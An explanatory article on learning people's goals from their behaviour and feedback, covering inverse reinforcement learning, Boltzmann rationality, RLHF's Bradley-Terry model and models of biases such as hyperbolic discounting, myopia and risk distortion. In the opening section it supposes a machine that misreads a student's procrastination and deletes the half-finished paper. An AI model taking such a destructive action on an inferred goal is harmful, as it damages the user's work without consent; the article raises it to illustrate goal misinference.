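# Learning from Human Feedback When the Human's Biases Are Not Known in Advance

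## How a machine infers goals from what people do

Machine-learning methods that use human feedback infer what people want from what they do, choose or rate, rather than from a goal written by a programmer. Developers use these methods to train chatbots, robots and route planners. People often act against their own aims, and a computer that assumes every action reflects what a person wants will learn the mistakes as goals. All of these methods therefore need some account of how people make mistakes. The problem is hardest when nobody knows beforehand what the mistakes are.

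*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes that the student makes no mistakes has to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. An observer who knows about the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, concludes that the student wanted to submit on time and misjudged the work. An observer who assumes only that the student errs at random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who attributes the behavior to hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate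 rewards far too much weight relative to later ones, might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. A machine that reached this conclusion could delete the half-finished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

The student does the same thing in every version. Only the assumed error differs, and the inferred goal changes with it.

### Rewards, policies and planners

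Researchers usually describe such situations as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each state and action. The person tries to maximize total reward, either up to some last step or with later rewards counting for less. Economists have long used the same framework under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

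*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who is looking for a meal in a town laid out as a small grid. The town has a vegetarian cafe and two identical donut stores, one slightly closer to her starting point than the other. The state is the square she stands on, an action is a step, and the reward function gives the value she places on each place to eat. Alice sets off along the shortest path to the cafe, but on the way she passes the farther donut store, goes in, and eats there.

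Alice's policy is the rule that determines which way she steps, or how likely each step is, from every square. Her planner is the process, errors included, that turns her reward function into that policy. Evans and colleagues add a second walker, Beth, who has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the donut store to reach the cafe. Alice and Beth want much the same thing but take different routes because their planners differ. Rohin Shah, discussing the 2019 paper with the podcast host Daniel Filan, described the planner as the part that contains the human biases.

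Regret is the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Suppose Alice values the cafe at 10 and a donut at 6, but gets a donut. Ignoring the effort of walking, her regret is 4. If the values are the other way round, she has lost only the few extra steps past the nearer store. So we can't calculate her regret from her walk without first determining what she wanted. In practice, the regret that matters most is the reward a person loses when a machine acts on an inferred reward function that differs from the person's true one.

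### Running the planner backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses planning, which goes from a reward function to actions, as the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan (2021). Machines use IRL instead of simply copying people because a reward function also applies in situations where nobody has shown the machine what to do. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

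The inference itself is an application of Bayes' theorem. Write b for the observed behaviour, r for a candidate reward function and d for the planner. Then

P(r | b, d) = P(b | r, d) × P(r) / P(b | d)

P(r) is the prior, or how plausible the reward function r was before any behavior was observed. P(b | r, d) is the likelihood. The machine computes it by running the planner d on r to get a policy, then finding how probable the observed actions are under that policy. The denominator makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1. If the machine has a model of how the world responds to actions, the planner uses it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the probabilities of chance events in the world multiply every candidate's likelihood by the same factor, so they cancel.

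Computing the likelihood requires choosing a planner, and some invented numbers for Alice show that this choice can reverse the inference. Suppose the prior is even between "prefers the cafe" and "prefers donuts", and the machine assumes that she errs only by random missteps. Her walk is unlikely under both goals, but a donut lover is more likely to end up in a donut store, so say the walk has probability 0.01 if she prefers the cafe and 0.04 if she prefers donuts. The machine then gives 80 percent to donuts. If it instead assumes a planner that gives in to nearby temptation without foreseeing it, a cafe lover would quite often walk exactly as Alice did, say with probability 0.36, while the figure for a donut lover stays at 0.04. With the same walk and prior, the machine now gives 90 percent to the cafe.

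When the planner is itself uncertain, the machine can put a prior on pairs of planner and reward function and infer both together:

P(r, d | b) ∝ P(b | r, d) × P(r, d)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Summing the result over all the planners considered gives the probability of each reward function. A pair of planner and reward function that reproduces the observed policy is called a decomposition of that policy. The worry throughout is that one policy can have several decompositions with very different goals.

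### Four kinds of evidence

The behaviour a machine learns from can include feedback as well as physical actions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that most of the signals people give to machines fit one scheme. The person chooses from a set of options, and the machine translates each option into a trajectory, a full course of states and actions, whose reward it can calculate. Ratings also fit this scheme, as in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), where a person scores a single trajectory within a fixed range.

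| Evidence | What the person does | Options the machine weighs it against |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task | Every trajectory the person could have shown |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two trajectories | The two trajectories on offer |
| Correction | Pushes a robot off its course | Every other push the person could have given |
| Rating | Scores one trajectory | Every other score on the scale |

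Some kinds of evidence rule out more reward functions than others. Jeon and colleagues use a grid containing a rug, and the unknown reward function has three parts: how the person feels about crossing the rug, about getting it dirty, and about reaching a goal square. If a person who never errs compares two paths to the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, that choice rules out every reward function in which crossing the rug is good. It doesn't narrow down the value of the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration rules out more, because the person could also have shown paths that graze the rug or never reach the goal, and chose none of them.

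However, the machine has to guess which alternatives the demonstrator had in mind, because nobody gives the demonstrator a list. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Even switching a robot off counts as a choice in this framework, because the person could have done nothing. More recently, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same framework to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. It uses one number, the rationality parameter, to represent how reliably people choose the better option.

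### Learning first, or learning while helping

The simplest way to use an inferred reward function is to finish learning it and then act on it. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the site Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a plan of roughly this kind, in which the machine observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make the world better according to those preferences. He noted that the machine could do the last step while working with the user and asking questions, but that variation is a different problem.

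*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes goal inference as an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and pursue the same reward function, which is the person's and which the machine does not know at the start. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The machine learns the goal while it acts, rather than in a separate phase, because knowing the goal makes it more helpful, and the person has a reason to teach it.

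People's behaviour is harder to interpret when they are teaching. Someone making coffee who knows that a robot is watching may stop to show it where the spare coffee is, even though this slows the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in a cooperative game where the robot must learn the person's goal, acting as if the robot did not exist is in general not the person's best policy. An observer who assumes that people act only to get the task done would have to treat the detour as a mistake or an unusual preference.

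*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets an assistance game in Minecraft, where a person builds a house that the assistant has never seen, out of more than 10^400 possible designs. When the assistant builds the walls too tall and the person breaks one block, the assistant removes the rest of the extra row. It can do that only because it has a model of how people act given a goal, so an assistance game needs a planner for the person just as IRL does. Regret has a slightly different meaning here because two parties share the result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the gap between the total reward the pair collected and what the best pair of policies would have collected in hindsight.

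### Random error and bias

Some errors, such as a slip of the hand or a lapse of attention, are random. People still choose the better option more often over many choices, so a machine that allows for some noise can recover the preference. A bias is a systematic departure from the best action for one's own reward function. It pushes choices in the same direction each time, so more observations of it look like more evidence for the wrong goal. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats the smoking as a preference will predict very well whether the person smokes tomorrow, but it will be wrong about what the person values.

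Shah told Filan that a machine that allows only for random error can mistake a systematic error for a goal. If a person makes the same mistake every time a situation arises, the machine can infer the true goal only by treating the mistakes as coin flips that all came up tails. Under its model, it is far more probable that the person wanted the result.

People also make errors from inexperience, which fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning, whereas most earlier work on modelling human error assumed that a person's policy stays fixed. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast these temporary errors with a cognitive bias that distorts what people learn from their own experience. Someone with such a bias can keep learning and still settle on a false belief.

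### Three states of knowledge about a bias

How far a machine can get depends on what its designers know about the planner before the data arrive.

The machine's designers may know the bias exactly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate a myopic driver, who plans only a short way ahead. In their example, a far-sighted driver behaves identically whether they prefer to go slowly or fast. The myopic driver merges and stays in lane if they prefer to go slowly, but starts to pass on the right if they prefer to go fast. A machine with the correct planning horizon for the driver can put that planner into the formula and infer only the reward function, and in this example the bias makes the driver's preference easier to infer. Designers rarely know the bias exactly outside a simulation because, as Chan and colleagues remark, real people show a mix of irrationalities, some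 of them not yet discovered.

More often the designers can name a bias family, a set of candidate biases written down beforehand, but don't know which one applies or how strong it is. Evans and colleagues treat hyperbolic discounting this way. A reward d steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the unknown strength of the discounting. When k = 0 there is no discounting, and when k = 1 a reward one step away counts for half. The machine infers k jointly with the person's tastes, the amount of random noise, and whether the person foresees their own temptation. In one test, a person ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, and the machine inferred a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A model without the discounting inferred a preference for donuts. This probability of 0.59 is appropriately modest, because noise could still explain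 the three meals, and it rises when the prior makes heavy noise less likely.

The true bias may also be missing from the designers' list. Suppose they have allowed for random slips and hyperbolic discounting in the graduate student's behavior, but have never heard of the planning fallacy. The true planner then has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' theorem keeps it at zero however many deadlines the student misses. The calculation still runs normally, but the listed candidates share all the probability, so the machine may assign a very high probability to the hypothesis that the student likes writing at night.

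Shah and colleagues started from the possibility that people may have systematic biases unlike any that researchers have described. They therefore had a neural network learn the planner from behaviour instead of relying on a list of known biases. But if the planner can be any function, then any reward function can be made to fit what the person did, so they had to add assumptions about the planner that could not be learned from the behaviour.

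## Treating human error as random noise

Most machines that learn from people use a planner with only one kind of error in it. The person usually picks the better option, occasionally picks a worse one, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Researchers call this assumption Boltzmann rationality, after a formula of the same shape in statistical physics. A person who faces several options chooses option o with probability

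P(o) = exp(β × r(o)) / Σ exp(β × r(o′))

Here r(o) is the reward of option o, and the sum runs over every available option o′, including o. The rationality parameter is β (beta). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose an option worse than the best one shrinks towards zero.

If two options are worth 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 chooses the better one with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73 percent. With β = 2, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88 percent. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so options worth 101 and 100 give the same percentages. β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product, so someone with β = 2 and rewards of 1 and 0 behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 and rewards of 2 and 0. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale themselves, usually by setting β to 1 or limiting how large the rewards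 can be.

### Where the formula comes from

The underlying rule comes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. It states that the relative odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Under this rule, someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee would still do so after the cafe adds juice to the menu. It follows that a person chooses each option with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths (Decision Science News, obituary of Luce). *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the strength of an option is the exponential of its reward, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

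IRL researchers derived the same formula in a different way. Early methods looked for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beat every alternative by a fixed margin. As Rawat and Rust explain, real demonstrations are too noisy for this, and the list of features always leaves out something the demonstrator cared about. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward for a driver's route as a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They then look for route probabilities that give the same average features as the drivers' real trips. Many sets of probabilities do, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows and adds no further preferences. In a road network without chance events, the result is the Boltzmann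 formula applied to whole routes.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted this model to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared an average of 79 percent of its distance with the real one, against 72 percent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. A machine that matches the drivers' average features is also guaranteed to get the same average reward as the drivers, whatever weights they really place on those features. But this guarantee holds equally for drivers with bad habits, so it doesn't show that the machine has learned what they want.

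Random errors can help the machine learn a person's preferences. A person who always takes the best option reveals nothing about how they rank the others, whereas a Boltzmann chooser sometimes takes the second best and, less often, the third. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses this to bound the error in the inferred reward function. The bound depends on how often the person visits each state. The paper also points out that a person would have to know the exact value of every option to err in exactly the Boltzmann proportions, so the formula is a poor description of someone who errs because they can't work those values out.

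### Comparisons use the same formula

When there are only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(β × r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It is also the usual basis for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to score answers so that the formula gives the raters' choices as high a probability as possible. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically use one fixed β for every rater and every comparison. Chatbot training therefore relies on much the same account of human error as the taxi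 study.

### When the error always points the same way

Suppose someone wants to stop snacking at night but gives in nine nights out of ten, so the odds of snacking are 9 to 1. Under the Boltzmann formula, the natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in reward. At β = 1, the machine infers that the snack is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than going without, even though the person would rather go without.

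More data increases the machine's confidence in this conclusion. After 100 nights with 90 lapses, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 to 2.9. After 10,000 nights with the same lapse rate, it runs from 2.13 to 2.26.

Choosing a smaller β only delays the mistake, because with any positive β the evidence still favours the goal that matches what the person does most often. Suppose there are only two possible goals, one in which the snack is worth 1 more than abstaining and one in which it is worth 1 less. Each lapse multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by exp(β), and each night of restraint divides them by the same amount. Nine lapses in ten nights therefore multiply the odds by exp(8β), which is about 3,000 at β = 1 and only 2.2 at β = 0.1. At the same rate of lapses, 100 nights multiply the odds by about 3,000 even at β = 0.1.

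Horter and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They built a training set from questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, and labelled the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four. After training, the model's rate of correct answers fell from 42 percent to about 1.7 percent, and the result was almost the same whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

### Fitting beta to each kind of feedback

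A well-chosen β can still limit the damage, because it sets how much weight the machine gives each piece of evidence. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it is worth measuring β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid with squares of four colours, and the unknown reward function gave each colour a value. To calibrate β, the researchers assigned each simulated person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and picked the β that made this feedback most probable. The machine then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

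Ghosal and colleagues compared this fitted β with a default of 1 and with an "oracle" that was given an exact model of how the person erred. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the machine does as well as possible and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β worked about as well as the oracle, and much better than the default if those people erred often.

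The harm came mainly from overestimating how rational people are. If a person picks an option worth 1 less than the best one, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β) under their true reward function, or 37 percent at β = 1 and 0.7 percent at β = 5. A machine that assumes β = 5 can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after a single mistake. If the assumed β is too low, the machine stays closer to its prior and learns more slowly. In the simulations, this hardly affected regret, although it made the inferred reward values less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing a low β when there is no good estimate.

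They then gave the simulated people biases that the machine had no model of. Myopic people gave later rewards too little weight, "extremal" people focused mainly on the most intense moment of a path, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the myopic and extremal people but not for the optimists. For people who were both myopic and extremal, average regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle. The last two figures are within each other's margin of error. In many other settings, a large gap still remained between the fitted β and the oracle.

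Calibration can work only if a β measured on one reward function also suits another. The best β barely changed between reward functions for simulated people who were myopic, but it varied more for optimists. Even a stable β may not be enough. When the simulated people were extremely myopic, the Boltzmann formula described their behaviour closely, but the machine still did worse than the oracle because nearly all the candidate reward functions fit that behaviour about equally well.

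Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the machine learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the machine could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were reliable, and comparisons were more informative when they were not. This is because an erratic demonstrator can do many uninformative things, while a well-chosen comparison has only two options, both informative. The study with people is weak evidence about biases because it is small and slippery controls produce something close to random error.

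The method also requires people to act on a reward function that someone else has assigned to them, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to arrange. Even perfect calibration would not let the machine learn from the night-time snacker. Suppose the researchers know that abstaining is worth 1 more than snacking to this person, who still gives in nine nights out of ten. The best-fitting β is then −2.2, but if the method allows no negative values, the estimate will be 0. The machine will then ignore the person's choices about snacks, which is better than learning the wrong goal from them, but it still won't learn that the person is better off abstaining.

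### Near-duplicate options

Luce's rule has another problem that arises even without bias. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960, and Blavatskyy (2023) recounts it as the red bus and blue bus example. A traveller goes by car half the time and by blue bus the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus, otherwise identical to the blue one. We would expect the traveller to drive as often as before and to split the remaining trips between the two buses. But Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips.

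Robots run into this all the time, because any path has countless near-copies. Bobu and colleagues give the example of two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two more paths on the right that are almost the same as the first, the probability of going left falls to 0.25. Their alternative, LESS, divides the weight of each path by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

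P(path) ∝ exp(r(path)) / D(path)

D is a path's total similarity to all the available paths, including itself. The left path has D = 1 and each of the three paths on the right has D = 3, so the three together weigh as much as the left path, and the probability of going left stays at 0.5.

In an online experiment, people who saw one path on each side chose the left one 47.5 percent of the time. Of the 37 people who saw three paths on the right, 41 percent went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann formula predicted 23 percent and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. LESS was closer, though neither model predicted the slight preference people showed for one of the paths on the right.

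Crowding also affects what a machine infers. A machine using the Boltzmann formula learns too little from a demonstrated path with many similar alternatives, because they take up much of the probability, and too much from a path with few. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative paths. With a single demonstration and a small sample, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann formula in two of the three tasks. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations for the laptop task, the Boltzmann formula was more consistent, but they could not tell whether it was also more accurate.

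How options are defined can matter even more than the correction. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. If drivers choose among whole routes, the formula gives each route a probability of one third. If they choose one turn at a time, it gives 50 percent to the route with its own first turn and 25 percent to each of the other two. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a defect because they think equally good routes should be equally likely. But Debreu's example supports the uneven split if the two routes that share a turn are nearly identical.

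LESS requires its designers to decide which features make two paths similar. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) avoids the problem in a block-building game by treating equivalent placements as a single action, which works when the designers know what the person is indifferent to. Neither approach corrects for bias. Snacking and abstaining are not near-duplicates, so LESS infers the same 2.2-unit preference for the snack.

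### Errors that a person repeats

The Boltzmann formula also treats each error as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, and the machine already has the person's reward function, which favors a short walk. If the person takes A four days in a row, most of us would expect A again on the fifth, since people have habits. The Boltzmann formula still predicts B, because past choices don't affect its predictions once the reward function is known.

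Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead of single trajectories:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following the policy π, with later rewards counting for less. The machine treats the person as having drawn one policy from this distribution and kept to it, so each action helps predict the next. Suppose there are only two habits, "usually A" and "usually B", that people follow their habit nine days in ten, and that the B habit has an expected total reward 1 higher. At β = 1, the machine starts with a 27 percent probability that the person has the A habit. One day on route A raises this to 77 percent, and four days raise it above 99.9 percent.

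Real policies are too numerous to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a random vector along with the current state, with each vector producing a different policy. They rewarded the network both for good policies and for variety. They tested it on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the ordinary Boltzmann formula was no better than random guessing at predicting a player's next move. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate other human players, even though it had seen no human data beforehand and had less than three minutes of play to adapt. Assistants trained with it also worked better with a simulated human partner than those trained with the Boltzmann formula.

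In these tests the machine was told the goal, delivering soup. The model also assumes that people are usually close to optimal. Laidlaw and Dragan expect it to improve reward inference too, but they leave this to future work, and the snacker example shows why it may not be easy. Suppose there are two possible habits, "usually snack" and "usually abstain", whose total values differ by 1. The snacking habit then has a prior probability of 73 percent if the person prefers snacking and 27 percent if they prefer abstaining. Once the habit is obvious, the evidence favours the wrong goal by 73 to 27, or 2.7 to 1, and further nights don't change that. This is an improvement on odds that grow every night. However, total value (J) adds up rewards over time, so if the habit loses a lot of reward, the odds can level off at a very high value in favour of the wrong goal.

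### The default in 2026

Researchers still start from the plain formula. Horter and colleagues describe a fixed β as the usual practice in RLHF in 2026, and Lazarski and Fisac use a Boltzmann policy as their basic model of a person working alone. Much current work keeps the formula but lets β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function of the state, so a person can be reliable in some situations and careless in others. If β is positive in every state, the better option is still always more likely to be chosen.

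Horter and colleagues go further and set β separately for each comparison. A language model judge estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and β falls towards 0 as this probability rises. Three biased comparisons can then count for less than one sound one. On the training data that left the fixed-β models only 1.7 percent correct, this method reached 67.6 percent. The judge did not know the correct answers, but the researchers had adjusted it for this dataset using 20 labelled examples of each type of bias, so they had already identified every bias. For the 21 types that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, the trained models' accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge was right less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most one point.

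## Models of particular biases

The Boltzmann formula allows people to pick the wrong option, but it assumes that they value every option correctly. Many of the biases psychologists describe distort how people value options. To model one of these biases, researchers change a step of the planner and usually add a parameter for the bias's strength.

They start from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of being in a state s to someone who plans perfectly:

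V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

The sum runs over every state s′ that could follow action a, and P(s′) is the probability of ending up there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. V appears on both sides, so a computer starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Chan and colleagues model human error by changing parts of the equation. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann choice gives random error, and altering the probabilities, rewards, discounting or sum gives various biases.

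### Discounting the future

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that is d days away feels worth r/(1 + kd). If k is 0.2 per day, a payment of 100 today is worth 100 and a payment of 110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or 91.7, so the person takes the 100. If both payments are moved 30 days into the future, the 100 is worth 100/7, or 14.3, and the 110 is worth 110/7.2, or 15.3, so the person plans to wait for the larger payment. The person keeps to that plan until five days before the 100 is due, when both payments are worth 50, and after that prefers the 100.

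The constant discount factor γ in the Bellman equation can't produce this reversal. Each day of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor, so someone who prefers 110 after 31 days to 100 after 30 also prefers 110 tomorrow to 100 today. Evans notes in his conference slides that any discounting other than this exponential kind makes people inconsistent over time.

People also differ in whether they see the reversal coming. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, call people who don't foresee it naive and people who do sophisticated. Evans and colleagues write both into one formula for the value of an action:

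EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here d is the delay between now and the step the person is imagining, and a′ is the action they expect to take next. A naive person predicts a′ using the delay d + 1, as if their future self would still weigh rewards the way they do today. A sophisticated person predicts a′ using a delay of zero, which is how they will actually choose at that point. Economists often use a simpler model of discounting, in which every reward after today is reduced by the same extra factor. Duke University's *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) defines a naive person in that model as someone who wrongly believes they will discount exponentially from tomorrow on.

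Invented numbers can illustrate this for Alice and Beth, the two walkers from the first section. In this example, k is 1 per step, the cafe is worth 10 and a donut is worth 6. The cafe is 12 steps away, the donut store on the way to it is 10 steps away, and the other donut store is 9 steps away. From the start, the cafe scores 10/13, or 0.77, and the donut stores score 0.55 and 0.60. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe. One step from the donut store, she goes in because the donut now scores 6/2 = 3, while the cafe, still three steps away, scores 10/4 = 2.5.

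Beth is sophisticated and predicts that this would happen to her. She values the nearer donut store at 0.60 and a 14-step route to the cafe that avoids temptation at 0.67, so she takes the longer route. If that route took 18 steps, she would value it at only 0.53 and would walk straight to the nearer donut store, despite liking the cafe more. O'Donoghue and Rabin found the same effect in general. Foresight reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks, but it makes people give in to immediate rewards even sooner. A machine that estimates k correctly can therefore still infer the wrong preferences if it gets a person's foresight wrong.

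### Looking only a few steps ahead

Chan and colleagues model short-sightedness either by lowering γ or by applying the Bellman equation only h times. In the second model, the person weighs rewards within h steps as usual and ignores later ones.

Suppose a reward of 4 lies two steps away and a reward of 10 lies six steps away in the other direction. A person with γ = 0.9 values the distant reward at 5.3 and the near one at 3.2, so they choose the 10. With γ = 0.5, the values are 0.16 and 1, so the person chooses the 4. Someone with a horizon of five steps also chooses the 4, because they don't see the 10. If the 10 moves one step closer, the person with the five-step horizon chooses it, while the person with γ = 0.5 still chooses the 4.

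### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

A person can plan well and still fail because they are wrong about what their actions do, like a driver who skids on an icy road. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model this by replacing the true probabilities P with T, the person's own beliefs about what follows each action:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

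The person then makes a Boltzmann choice with β = 1, using Q in place of the reward. V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions, which is a smoothed version of the maximum of Q.

Because T and r are both unknown, the machine first observes the person doing practice tasks with known reward functions, and looks for the T that makes their actions most probable. The practice tasks need different targets, because if the person only ever steered towards one, the belief that every button leads to it would explain all their actions. The machine then keeps T fixed and infers the reward function for new tasks.

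Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated people moving around a 7-by-7 grid with scrambled controls, so that "left" might move them down. The method recovered the scrambling well when it was the same everywhere and less well when it varied from square to square. Using the learned T, IRL found accurate reward functions from demonstrations on which standard IRL had failed. Another method, which tried to infer the beliefs and the rewards at the same time, did better than random guessing but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method.

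They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the best-fitting T was a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one. To correct the controls, the computer worked out where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then fired the thrusters that would take it there in the real one. With this correction, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

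This is indirect evidence about what the players believed. The correction also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might help any player, whatever they think about gravity. Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated people. In tasks with continuous movement, their models of belief had at most seven parameters and could not represent a misconception that those parameters didn't cover.

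### Distorted risk

Standard IRL also assumes that people facing uncertain outcomes care only about the average. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, let people lean towards the worst case instead. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and score an uncertain cost Z as

ρ(Z) = max over q in B of E_q[Z]

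B is a set of probability assignments, and E_q[Z] is the average cost if the assignment q is correct. The person acts as if the assignment in B with the highest average cost were correct. They are risk-neutral if B contains only the true probabilities, and they plan for the worst outcome if B contains every possible assignment.

One widely used risk measure is conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a driver following close behind another car has a 2.5 percent chance of a crash with a loss of 100, while hanging back brings a certain loss of 5. The average loss from staying close is 2.5, so a risk-neutral driver stays close. A driver with α = 0.25 considers only the worst quarter of outcomes. Crashes make up a tenth of that quarter, so the average loss from staying close is 10, and this driver hangs back.

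In the experiment, ten people followed an erratic car in a driving game. Every two seconds the lead car picked one of five speed settings at random, and it had a 2.5 percent chance of slowing sharply. Some players dropped back just before each change and then closed the gap, while others stayed close throughout. Majumdar and colleagues inferred each player's costs from the moments after a change, when the lead car's speed was no longer uncertain, and then inferred B from how the player had prepared for the change. With one minute of training data per player, the resulting model predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten, by up to about 30 percent. For one player its error was 11.6, against 5.6 for the risk-neutral model, because the data had hardly narrowed B.

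A large B can reflect either caution or a mistaken belief about how often the lead car brakes, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that their most cautious player may also have overestimated how much the lead car slowed down.

Some attitudes to risk lead to choices that no reward function can explain. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when red pays 10 dollars, and also when black does. The first choice implies a belief that the unknown urn is less than half red, and the second implies a belief that it is less than half black. Changing how much someone values 10 dollars can't reconcile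 the two choices, but they are consistent if the person judges each bet by its worst case over a set B of possible mixes that includes both mostly red and mostly black ones.

### Optimism

To model optimism, Chan and colleagues multiply each true probability by a factor that grows with the value of the outcome, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P_ω(s′) ∝ P(s′) × exp(ω × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)])

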